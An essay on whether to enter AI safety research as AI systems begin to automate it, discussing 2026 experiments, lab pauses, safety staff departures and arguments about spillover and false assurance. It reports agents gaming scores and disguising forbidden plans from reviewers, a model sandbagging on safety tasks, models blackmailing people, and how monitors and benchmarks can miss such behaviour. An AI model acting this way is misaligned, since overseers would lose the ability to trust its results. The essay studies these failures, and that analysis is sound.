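### One model on both kinds of task

In 2026 two groups of researchers tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on opposite ends of this range. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave it problems whose solutions could be scored. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks, and for each one a small open model that showed it. Five copies of Opus then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, a copy read a survey of published methods, proposed its own, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score.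 Before trying again, it could see what the other copies had tried.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

and combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55%, but a geometric mean of only 32%. If it fails to improve even one benchmark, it gets zero. This makes it hard to do well by exploiting a single test. Chen and colleagues also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

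Opus found methods that reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. The methods also worked on a benchmark Opus had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For sycophancy, two runs of the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people for seven of the ten failures. They had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures, Opus's best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

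That is impressive, but the comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't see a score and try again, which is a severe disadvantage when one weak benchmark reduces the total to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. Opus's result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, random noise in the scores would put the top score more than two and a half standard deviations above the average by chance.

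In an early test of the labs' plan, Chen and colleagues asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix.

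Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 problems without a score. The problems were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and GPU credits to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

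The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the choices of method "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had tried only a few signals before concluding that no useful one existed.

The agents could handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

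The agents lacked judgement about what to do next. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Neither spent even half of its budget for model usage, although the papers weren't good enough according to their own reviews.

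Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way, so the software around Opus is less likely to have been the cause. Stronger models were already available when the results came out, and the verdict may not hold for them. Comparing the two experiments is still informative because both used the same model. Opus could generate hundreds of ideas and keep the best when it had a score to improve, but without a score it stopped early and defended the work it had already done.

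OpenAI's account of its own staff fits this pattern. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Yet over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, and an AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work.

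The system OpenAI wants by March 2028 would have to do more of that planning. According to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

### Whether anyone could trust the results

For AI systems to take over safety research, people need to be able to tell whether their work is good. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), even with scores and monitors in place. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheats became a reported method, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

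Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated safety research could be badly misleading even if the AI systems never try to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

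They are also concerned about how a lab combines its evidence. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all five rely on the same false assumption, which would make them all miss the model. The chance that all five miss it is then about 5%, more than 150 times higher, although each test alone is nearly as good as before. Many copies of one model are especially likely to share errors of this kind in their research, and they may produce too much of it for anyone to trace the errors.

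Carlsmith is more hopeful. Like Leike, he wants labs to aim first for a safe AI researcher as good as the best human experts, which Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Anyone who could align a superintelligence could also build this researcher, so it is no harder to build, and it may be much easier. People already have a good record of evaluating human-level research when they can test it by experiment. Labs could therefore automate empirical research first, then use a huge amount of it to find better ways of supervising conceptual research.

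Companies have commercial reasons to work on checking AI research, since a firm that wants AI to design drugs needs to know when the AI is wrong. But as Carlsmith points out, a firm can usually try again after a mistake in a drug project, and it may not get a second attempt after a mistake in the evidence that a very capable model is safe. Labs may also automate capabilities research first and turn to other sciences too late.

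The hardest thing to check in safety research done by AI systems may be whether anything is missing. A researcher can confirm a hidden assumption that an AI reviewer points out, but learns much less from a report that there are none. More experiments help only if somebody thinks of one that would reveal what was missed.

When people can't fully check someone's work, they usually rely on trust. A manager whose review would catch honest bugs, but not deliberately hidden ones, can still rely on an employee who doesn't want to hide any. People can't yet trust AI systems in this way. frmsaul cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra was caught sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety research tasks. Carlsmith lists sandbagging among the ways his plan could fail, along with too little data, time, staff and compute.

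Handing safety research to AI systems could work, but labs need to do a good deal of research first. They need to learn how to tell when an AI researcher is deliberately underperforming, which proxies predict real behaviour, and what the limits of supervision are. If they leave these questions to the AI systems too, they will have to rely on the systems' answers to judge whether those answers can be trusted.

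### Why the work can't all wait until the end

In 2023, before AI systems could do much safety research, Steven Byrnes argued in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* against postponing that research until the endgame, his term for the period when people are already working with AI powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control. He accepts that some research has to wait until then, because nobody can look for bugs in a program that doesn't exist yet.

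He doesn't think the fact that researchers will know more in the endgame is a good reason to move resources there from today's research. They will also be in a hurry, since a less careful developer may be close behind. Like Soares, he thinks extra people can't speed up some of the work, such as building complicated tools and refining arguments until most experts accept them. Researchers can see a model deceive people without knowing how to stop it, and a quick fix might only make the deception harder to see. If the whole design turns out to be wrong, there may be no time to start again.

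Some of these points are weaker now. Byrnes wrote that nobody can hire a hundred times as many good researchers at short notice, but a lab with enough compute can run a hundred copies of a good AI researcher. The agents' performance in the NeurIPS experiment suggests that building tools may become quick too. If AI systems think faster than people, they could even shorten the sequential research that Soares worries about, although they would still have to wait for long experiments to finish.

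His points about people have held up better. A lab's leaders have to understand a warning before they act on it, and regulators have to agree on what counts as evidence. Faster AI won't speed up either process much, nor will it make it much quicker to change a design that a company has already spent billions on. Changing a design is much easier if the hint comes early.

Byrnes also rejects the argument that we should reach the endgame sooner so that the important research can begin. He compares this to putting every safety researcher into hibernation for some years and then waking them up, when it would be better for them to work through those years and carry on afterwards. One commenter doubted that many people believe this argument. Another offered a more serious version, in which three developers have the best models and one of them cares a lot about safety. Perhaps a third of automated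 research would then go to safety, but the share might be only an eighth if they waited until several less careful companies had caught up.

The point about who leads is reasonable, but the fractions are guesses. They rest on several assumptions the commenter listed, including that early systems can do useful alignment research and are safe enough to use for it. The point is also not a reason to stop human research in the meantime.

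### Starting research for AI systems to finish

Vladimir Nesov thinks that even very slow research can be useful if AI arrives soon. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), his post on the forum LessWrong, considers research that would take people decades to finish, in subjects such as decision theory and the foundations of agency, which have few immediate uses. Even an incomplete theory can show an AI doing this research what to work on. Without it, people would have to depend more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising.

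Research that a person leaves unfinished can still be in time if it is clear enough for an AI system to continue and the system gets it ready for a lab to adopt before the cut-off date.

Chen and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. The AI agents relied heavily on what people had already published. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed were variations on one approach that built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier literature, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this compares only one run with another. But these problems had a score, unlike Nesov's subjects, so the agents would have found out if the literature had misled them.

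They may need a human start for that reason. The NeurIPS agents gave up their best ideas after the first poor result. From a half-finished programme, an agent could learn which failures to expect, which of them would be fatal to the idea, and why the idea is worth more than a few hours of work.

One commenter on Nesov's post thought that short timelines still reduce the usefulness of long-term research by perhaps a factor of ten, because deep theory takes time away from monitoring existing models. The commenter also warned that a mistaken theory could mislead future AI researchers, and that people who do long-term research have an obvious motive to believe Nesov.

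Another commenter pointed out that somebody has to choose to give the research programme to the AI systems. If a lab's leaders don't respect the research, it may get none of the lab's compute. Credibility and a clear explanation of the research therefore matter more than they would if people were going to finish it themselves. A third replied that outsiders can use public models without asking anyone at a lab, but others doubted that labs would keep selling access to their best systems once those systems could automate research.

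Nesov's argument seems right about the direction of the effect but does little to establish its size. It gives a theorist who already has a promising idea a good reason to write it down now, including the failed attempts and how to recognise a solution. It is a much weaker reason for someone else to spend four years learning the theory, because the handover to AI systems might happen before they have anything to add.

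### The human work that keeps its value

Human suggestions for methods are quickly losing value on problems that already have a score to measure progress. Chen and colleagues got about the same results from 30 runs that started from a human idea as from 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting GPUs.

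People, not the agents, chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and the agents would have had nothing to improve without them. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Someone who notices one of these failures early and shows that it could become dangerous gives automated researchers a problem to work on for thousands of hours.

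Good tests also make the research that uses them more valuable. When Opus had only one benchmark to improve, its methods did not carry over to other benchmarks. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would take days to test. Capabilities research gets quicker feedback, so Chen and colleagues fear that alignment would improve more slowly. A short test that reliably predicted the long one's results would help a great deal.

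No broad benchmark measures how well AI systems do safety research. frmsaul mentions AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench, which each cover one aspect, and proposes a large benchmark that labs would compete on. Researchers could use it to decide which tasks to delegate to which model, and a surprisingly low score might reveal sandbagging. But a model that can recognise the benchmark could do well on it and sandbag elsewhere. frmsaul would have people decide which numbers are worth improving, model possible threats and interpret surprising results.

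People who can judge results will be valuable for as long as nobody knows how good the AI judges are. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agents rejected every draft in their own reviews, and the human experts agreed. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or rejected everything. A newcomer could help run a useful experiment that mixes in some good papers and some with carefully hidden flaws.

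People usually develop judgement by writing the code and running the experiments that AI systems now handle, so a newcomer who delegates all of this from the first day may never learn to see what is wrong with a result. Newcomers would probably benefit from doing a few projects slowly, predicting each result in advance and checking the agent's work by hand. Large engineering projects can often wait until an agent can do them in a weekend.

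### When people should stop entering the field

The question "Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical AI safety careers?" appeared in a June 2025 LessWrong post that linked to Nesov's argument. One possible answer is that they should stop when AI systems do the research better than people do.

For the field as a whole, it would be too early to stop using human researchers as soon as AI systems outperform them. Suppose AI reviewers miss 5% of serious errors, and a human reviewer catches only one in five, but the human's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Using both would reduce the share missed from 5% to 4%, so the person is still worth having despite being a far worse reviewer. People become unnecessary only when adding one no longer improves the result, or when the same money would do more good spent on compute.

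There should also be evidence for this that doesn't come entirely from the AI systems. One sign would be that researchers who give agents their unpublished questions start to accept most of the agents' papers, and that independent reviewers agree with them. Another would be that AI reviewers reliably find planted flaws, including in conceptual arguments. The rate of human intervention at labs might also fall for long tasks, without staff later discovering more mistakes. By the end of 2026, the published evidence showed none of these.

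A newcomer who waits for such signs could decide too late. Someone who needs two years to become useful has to ask whether people will still be useful in two years, and for how long after that. If they think there is a 60% chance that AI systems will have taken over all the research by then, the expected value of entering falls by at least 60%, which might make another career better.

AI that can do all safety research can probably do most capabilities research too, so the date when it replaces human safety researchers may be close to the cut-off date. An estimate of the research's value that already accounts for the chance of arriving after the cut-off date includes most of the loss from being replaced, and subtracting that loss again would count it twice. The only additional loss comes from the time between the two dates, when research could still change the outcome but people would no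 longer be doing it.

The answer also depends on what the person wants to do. Someone who wants to design tests, investigate new failures or check AI researchers' claims still has good reasons to enter the field, particularly if they can start within a year. But even now, someone who only wants to improve a model's score on an existing safety benchmark should probably choose something else.

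## Whether labs use safety research, and whether it can do harm

A good method that is ready before the cut-off date changes nothing if no lab uses it. The expected-value formula includes the probability that a lab will use it, but so far that probability has been a guess. The labs' behaviour in 2026 gives some evidence about it. The formula also assumes that safety research never does harm, which several critics dispute.

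### What makes a lab adopt a method

Using a safety method takes compute and staff time and can delay a lab's products. The lab bears nearly all of the cost, while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to people outside the company. As an invented example, suppose a method would cost a lab $2 billion in delayed sales and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The world would gain $10 billion in expectation. But the owners of a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so their expected gain is at most $1 billion and they would rather do without the method. This gap between the owners' gain and the world's is probably the main reason labs adopt cheap methods more readily than expensive ones.

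Labs will use a safety method if it also makes money. Customers want an agent that ignores instructions hidden in a web page, so a lab will pay for a defence against them whatever it thinks about superintelligence. Labs are also more likely to use a method that fits the way they already train their models. Anthropic could use extra data and prompts to stop its models from blackmailing people, and engineers can add these without redesigning anything. Debate, by contrast, would need a new kind of training with two models and a judge.

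Even a method that takes few resources needs someone at the lab who knows about it, can reproduce the result on an internal model and will argue for the compute. An outside researcher can improve the odds of adoption by finding this person before starting the project and asking what result would persuade their colleagues.

Outside pressure makes it harder for a lab to refuse to use safety research. OpenAI had monitors that could have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, but it wasn't running them on the tests involved. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI says it has since introduced a new monitoring system, made engineers use tougher guardrails in tests, and begun to share more about cases where models misbehave.

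Here is a rough guess at how a lab would respond to five kinds of result:

| Result | Cost to the lab | Commercial benefit | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simpler way to train on preferences | None, it saves work | High | Adopts it within a year |
| A defence against hidden instructions | Low | High | Adopts it quickly |
| A monitor for the lab's own agents | Moderate | Some | Adopts it after a scare, or if staff push for it |
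| A rule that keeps models' reasoning readable | Perhaps a more efficient model | Little | Waits for rivals to agree |
| Evidence that a model deceives people, with no fix | A delayed or cancelled release | None, unless customers would notice | Depends on who is pressing |

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI faced concerns that the designs of its latest models make their chain of thought harder to monitor, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI agrees that labs should preserve the ability to monitor models, but says this requires a commitment from the whole industry. That is reasonable, since a lab that gives up a better design alone could fall behind. But it means a researcher who proves that a readable chain of thought is essential can't expect any one lab to act on the proof. Finding a way to monitor the new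 designs that takes few extra resources might achieve more.

A finding whose only use is to justify delay meets hardly any of the conditions, but labs do sometimes act on one. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems reportedly said had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. The model also often ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, so customers might not have liked it. The next day OpenAI launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price. It would be much harder for evidence to delay a release if the model were an excellent product and the lab had nothing else to sell.

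### The labs' record on pauses and pledges

The cancelled release was one of several costly decisions that year. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training and tool use for its most capable models after more trouble with its agents. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The labs made most of these decisions after something had already gone wrong, so they are weak evidence that a lab would devote resources to preventing a danger nobody has seen yet. But they suggest that a lab is most likely to adopt a new method when it has stopped training and wants to start again. If researchers have already tested a safeguard that would let it resume, the lab could adopt it within weeks.

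Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for its assessment of how fast the company's research was speeding up, but redacted much of the evidence. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was still finalising its contracts.

Older promises have fared worse. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on aligning superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Less than a year later both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never delivered the 20%. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's total compute would have shrunk as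 OpenAI bought more.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful lab that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, but a close race is when the promise would have mattered. Six months later Anthropic paused some of its training anyway, so its written pledges seem to be a poor guide to whether it will pause.

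OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is more worrying for anyone who studies monitoring. The company knew that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It published the finding and funded more research, but released the model without waiting for the results.

A lab's chance of adopting a monitor is probably well over one half if the monitor adds a few per cent to running costs and someone inside the lab supports it. The chance may be below one in ten for a method that would make the lab fall behind its rivals, unless a rule or agreement binds them too.

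### Robinson's resignation and the three dismissals

In about a week, OpenAI lost four people who worked on safety. In his three and a half years there, David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, including Astra's, and of the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. He explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) and Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*.

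Robinson objects to "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system, finds the problems and then strengthens the safeguards. He thinks this makes regular failures inevitable, and that they get bigger as models become more capable. He wants labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience in keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe.

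Robinson doesn't think better management would be enough. In extracts that Mowshowitz reproduces, Robinson calls alignment a science problem, because nobody yet knows how to make models choose safely when people aren't looking. He says labs need both new research and safety engineers from other industries. An experienced engineer from aviation or nuclear power could therefore enter the field without first taking a machine-learning course.

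OpenAI confirmed that David Robinson had left. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, a spokesman said the company was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He added that it was strengthening security and working more with outside evaluators. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique correct. Another employee defended iterative deployment as a massive success, arguing that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this by releasing models.

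The dismissals are harder to interpret. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees, who it said had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The newspaper also reported that they had allegedly given information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

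In an open letter, the three denied mishandling information. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the July attack, and believed he was following the company's norms when he talked to outside evaluators. Balesni had been trying to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang wrote separately that OpenAI had told her she was fired for accessing an executive's inbox. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and she had asked the IT team to remove it.

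OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It did not describe the breach, so outsiders can't tell who is right. All three had spoken openly about the dangers of AI. Korbak wrote in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

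The episode could make it harder for labs to use outside research. The letter describes employees as afraid and unsure what they may discuss with outside experts. Its writers have an interest in saying this, but unclear rules could discourage such conversations even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. An outsider's contact at the lab may now be less willing to talk.

### Working inside a lab or outside one

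Access is the best reason to work inside a lab. Outsiders had little chance to study the internal model behind the July attack before it happened. METR's investigators got only six days on site afterwards, while an employee may have access all year.

It's less clear how much influence an employee has. Someone inside can change the default settings of a test, leave a written record of their concerns, or persuade a colleague over lunch. Capabilities researchers who never meet anyone worried about their work will probably worry less themselves. But a newcomer won't decide how fast the company moves, and their manager can move them to product work. Robinson, who had far more standing, concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

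Employees also can't publish whatever they like, and a method that stays secret helps only one lab. Some people would accept these limits because they plan to warn the public if they see something terrible. However, a lab is likely to reserve its most sensitive information for senior staff, and someone who speaks out will probably lose access, so they can do it only once. They may also wait too long for evidence that would convince the public.

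Money affects people's judgement too. Someone with most of their savings in a lab's shares has a financial incentive to believe that the risks are manageable. Outside evaluators have less of this incentive, but they need the labs' permission to see unreleased models, which could make them reluctant to embarrass a company.

A lab job makes sense for someone whose project needs unreleased models or changes to the lab's own procedures. Someone who wants to check the labs' claims, or whose findings might justify delay, should probably work elsewhere, so that a lab manager can't suppress the results. Anyone who can get an offer from a frontier lab can usually do good research outside one.

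Some people in the field advise against taking any job at a frontier lab, even in safety. They think most safety work there makes it easier to keep building more powerful models.

### Capability spillovers

Part of this objection concerns capability spillover, where work meant to make AI safe also makes it more capable. "Capability" can mean the range of things a model can do, or how easily people can get it to do what they want. Alignment research improves the second almost by definition. An assistant that follows instructions is both safer and a better product, and the money it earns can pay for a more powerful model.

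The usual example is learning from human feedback, which began as safety research and helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of users. Sterri and Skjelbred write in *Automation and Its Discontents* that such techniques have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success. They also cite a critical discussion of this claim by Christiano, who helped develop the technique.

The harm depends on what would have happened without the research. Companies with large language models had strong reasons to make them useful, and training on examples of good answers already helped, so safety researchers may have brought chatbots forward by only some months. A delay might also have made things worse. If models had stayed awkward to use, labs might have kept scaling them while the public underrated them, until someone released a much more powerful one with little warning.

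Suppose that getting AGI a year later would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is another invented number. The better monitor in the earlier example had an expected benefit of 0.0125 points, so by this rough calculation it would do more harm than good if spillover from it brought AGI forward by more than about four and a half days.

Few researchers could do that much damage. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and contribute equally, a year of one person's work brings AGI forward by less than an hour. A typical safety researcher probably speeds it up by even less. But the inventors of learning from human feedback, the safety method that labs have used most, could easily have brought it forward by more than the limit of four and a half days.

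Labs adopt methods that make their products better, and those are the methods most likely to speed up AI. A researcher who chooses projects only by their chance of adoption will therefore tend to choose ones that speed up AI a lot. Model organisms and monitors for a lab's own agents seem to be better choices, because they can be useful for safety without making the product much more attractive. Even these have some risk. A lab that can trust its agents will give them more work, including capabilities research. A lab may also train its next model to do well on a test of dangerous abilities.

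### False assurance and legitimacy

Safety research can also do harm by making a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a lab will release a model only if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 2%. The lab correctly estimates that its new model has a 10% risk, so it holds the model back. Then a researcher finds a fix that removes all the bad behaviour anyone can see. The true risk falls to 6%, but the lab's estimate falls to 1%, so the lab releases the model. The research has made the model safer, but the risk to the world has risen from close to zero to 6%.

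This happens only if the lab would otherwise have withheld the model. If the lab would have released it anyway, the fix does good by lowering the risk from 10% to 6%. The danger is greatest when the lab is cautious, the problem is hard to see, and the fix mainly treats the symptoms.

Researchers can reduce this danger by measuring how often a test misses a model with a planted fault, and by saying what their results do not show. Apollo, for example, declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra as substantial evidence. But this may not be enough. Mowshowitz thinks Astra's safety report, which Robinson led, makes it obvious to an attentive reader that things are going badly wrong, but OpenAI published it and released the model anyway. People who never read such a report may still be reassured that it exists.

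Respected safety researchers can reassure people in the same way just by working at a lab. The lab can point to them when it recruits idealistic engineers or argues against stricter rules. But they can also withdraw their support. Robinson's essay attracted attention partly because he had written so many of the company's safety reports. This is less of a concern for newcomers than for well-known researchers, because newcomers lend a lab much less credibility.

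### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a more general argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures can increase the eventual damage. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones, and it would be kinder to refuse her the chalk.

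They apply this to AI with four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

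It follows that we should not provide safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, because apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion, and ask which premise to give up. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

A small model shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose each generation of AI has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster, and the damage doubles each time, from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on. Counting only the first disaster,

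expected damage = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*)² × *p* × 4 + …

If development never stops, this adds up to *p*/(2*p* − 1) when *p* is more than one half and grows without limit otherwise. But if people stop after three generations, only the first three terms count.

| Chance of disaster in each generation | Expected damage if development never stops | Expected damage if it stops after three generations |
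|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 3.00 | 1.46 |
| 10% | No limit | 0.60 |
| 1% | No limit | 0.07 |

In the middle column, better safety always makes things worse, as the three philosophers claim. In the right-hand column, a small improvement from 80% to 60% also does harm, but a large one does a lot of good, because development probably stops before any disaster happens. With a 1% risk in each generation, the chance of getting through all three without a disaster is 97%.

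Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne anticipate the objection that safety could improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. They add that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage even by acting at random. And if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, they argue, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the results will be worse the later this happens.

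These are good reasons to doubt that safety can keep up forever, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it can keep up for a few generations. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that the philosophers had missed safety advocates' main proposal, which is to pause or halt. The climber analogy fits this proposal badly, since a pause or halt amounts to asking the climber to come down. Another commenter, who develops alignment methods, admitted that his own work was vulnerable to the argument, but noted that people seemed to be rushing ahead even without any promising methods. If labs will build equally powerful AI without safety methods, the third premise is false.

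The philosophers also consider the reply that people learn from failures. A serious accident might teach researchers more than a minor one, or even persuade humanity to stop climbing. They think the last hope is somewhat naive, but admit that they can't conclusively refute it. They also accept that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it, such as handles on the rock face that the climber can grab as she slips. In AI, a monitor that can shut an agent down may do both, since it can stop an attack that has already begun.

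### Whether preventing accidents makes a ban less likely

Cappelen and Hawthorne make a related argument with Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity could survive: the science of AI stalls, the world bans dangerous research, the AI systems' goals prevent them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. A catastrophe would happen only if all four failed. They think accidents could help win support for a ban, so preventing accidents might make a ban less likely.

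Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between alignment and a ban. Suppose a ban has a 20% chance of success, alignment has a 50% chance if there is no ban, and nothing else can save us. The risk of destruction is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If safety research raises the chance of alignment to 52% but lowers the chance of a ban to 15%, the risk rises to 0.85 × 0.48, or 40.8%.

Sterri and Skjelbred find the argument appealing but doubt that anyone should act on it. They think it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. An accident would have to be bad enough to alarm people but not so bad that it is too late to respond. Companies could present a smaller one as a fixable glitch, and there may be no warning if dangerous systems behave well until they are strong enough to win. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne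 reply that they don't support causing accidents or allowing them. They want people to put more effort into using an accident to change policy once it has happened.

Other critics question how likely destruction is. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, points out that nation-states have conflicting goals and usually don't destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that countries deter each other because they are roughly comparable in power, and humans may be unable to deter a superintelligence. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, argues that humanity may survive in other ways, for example if well-aligned AI systems hold the dangerous ones back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that the bound is far too high. Vredenburgh distinguishes sudden disasters from harm that builds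 up slowly, which may never produce a single accident for people to rally around.

The Hugging Face attack is a partial test of the idea that accidents lead to restrictions. It killed nobody. By early October, labs had paused some training and six companies had signed a voluntary safety pledge, but there was no ban. Safety researchers helped bring about even this limited response. METR's investigators told the public how many agents had taken part and what they were trying to do. Otherwise, people would have had to rely on OpenAI alone for this information. So someone who thinks only a ban can save us could still do useful technical work by investigating accidents and near misses and publishing what went wrong.

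## How slowing development changes the value of research

People can also delay the cut-off date by slowing AI development. If a slowdown adds two years to each of the invented cut-off dates used earlier (1.5, 3, 6 and 15 years), a newcomer with a four-year lag can expect 5.15 useful years instead of 3.8, and the chance of having none falls from 45% to 20%. With the second set of probabilities, which gives the early dates more weight, the expected useful years rise by about two thirds, from 1.6 to 2.65. In this simple count, a two-year delay helps a newcomer exactly as much as shortening the lag by two years, and it also gives everyone else in the field two more years.

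Delaying AI development makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time to work on safety. If labs stop for two years and nobody learns anything, they will build the same dangerous system two years later. So a delay is more valuable when people are doing safety research, and the extra time makes that research more likely to be ready when it's needed.

### Time with each model

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country or company that races to build AGI first makes safety research less effective. If racing doubles the speed of development, each model is the best available for only half as long, so researchers get less done with it. This happens at every level of capability, so by the time developers reach a dangerous level, they know less about safety than they would have at the slower pace.

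Halving the time that a model remains the best could easily cut the time for useful research on it by more than half. If researchers need two months to adapt their tools to each new model, they have four months of useful work on a model that is the best for six months, but only one month on a model that is the best for three.

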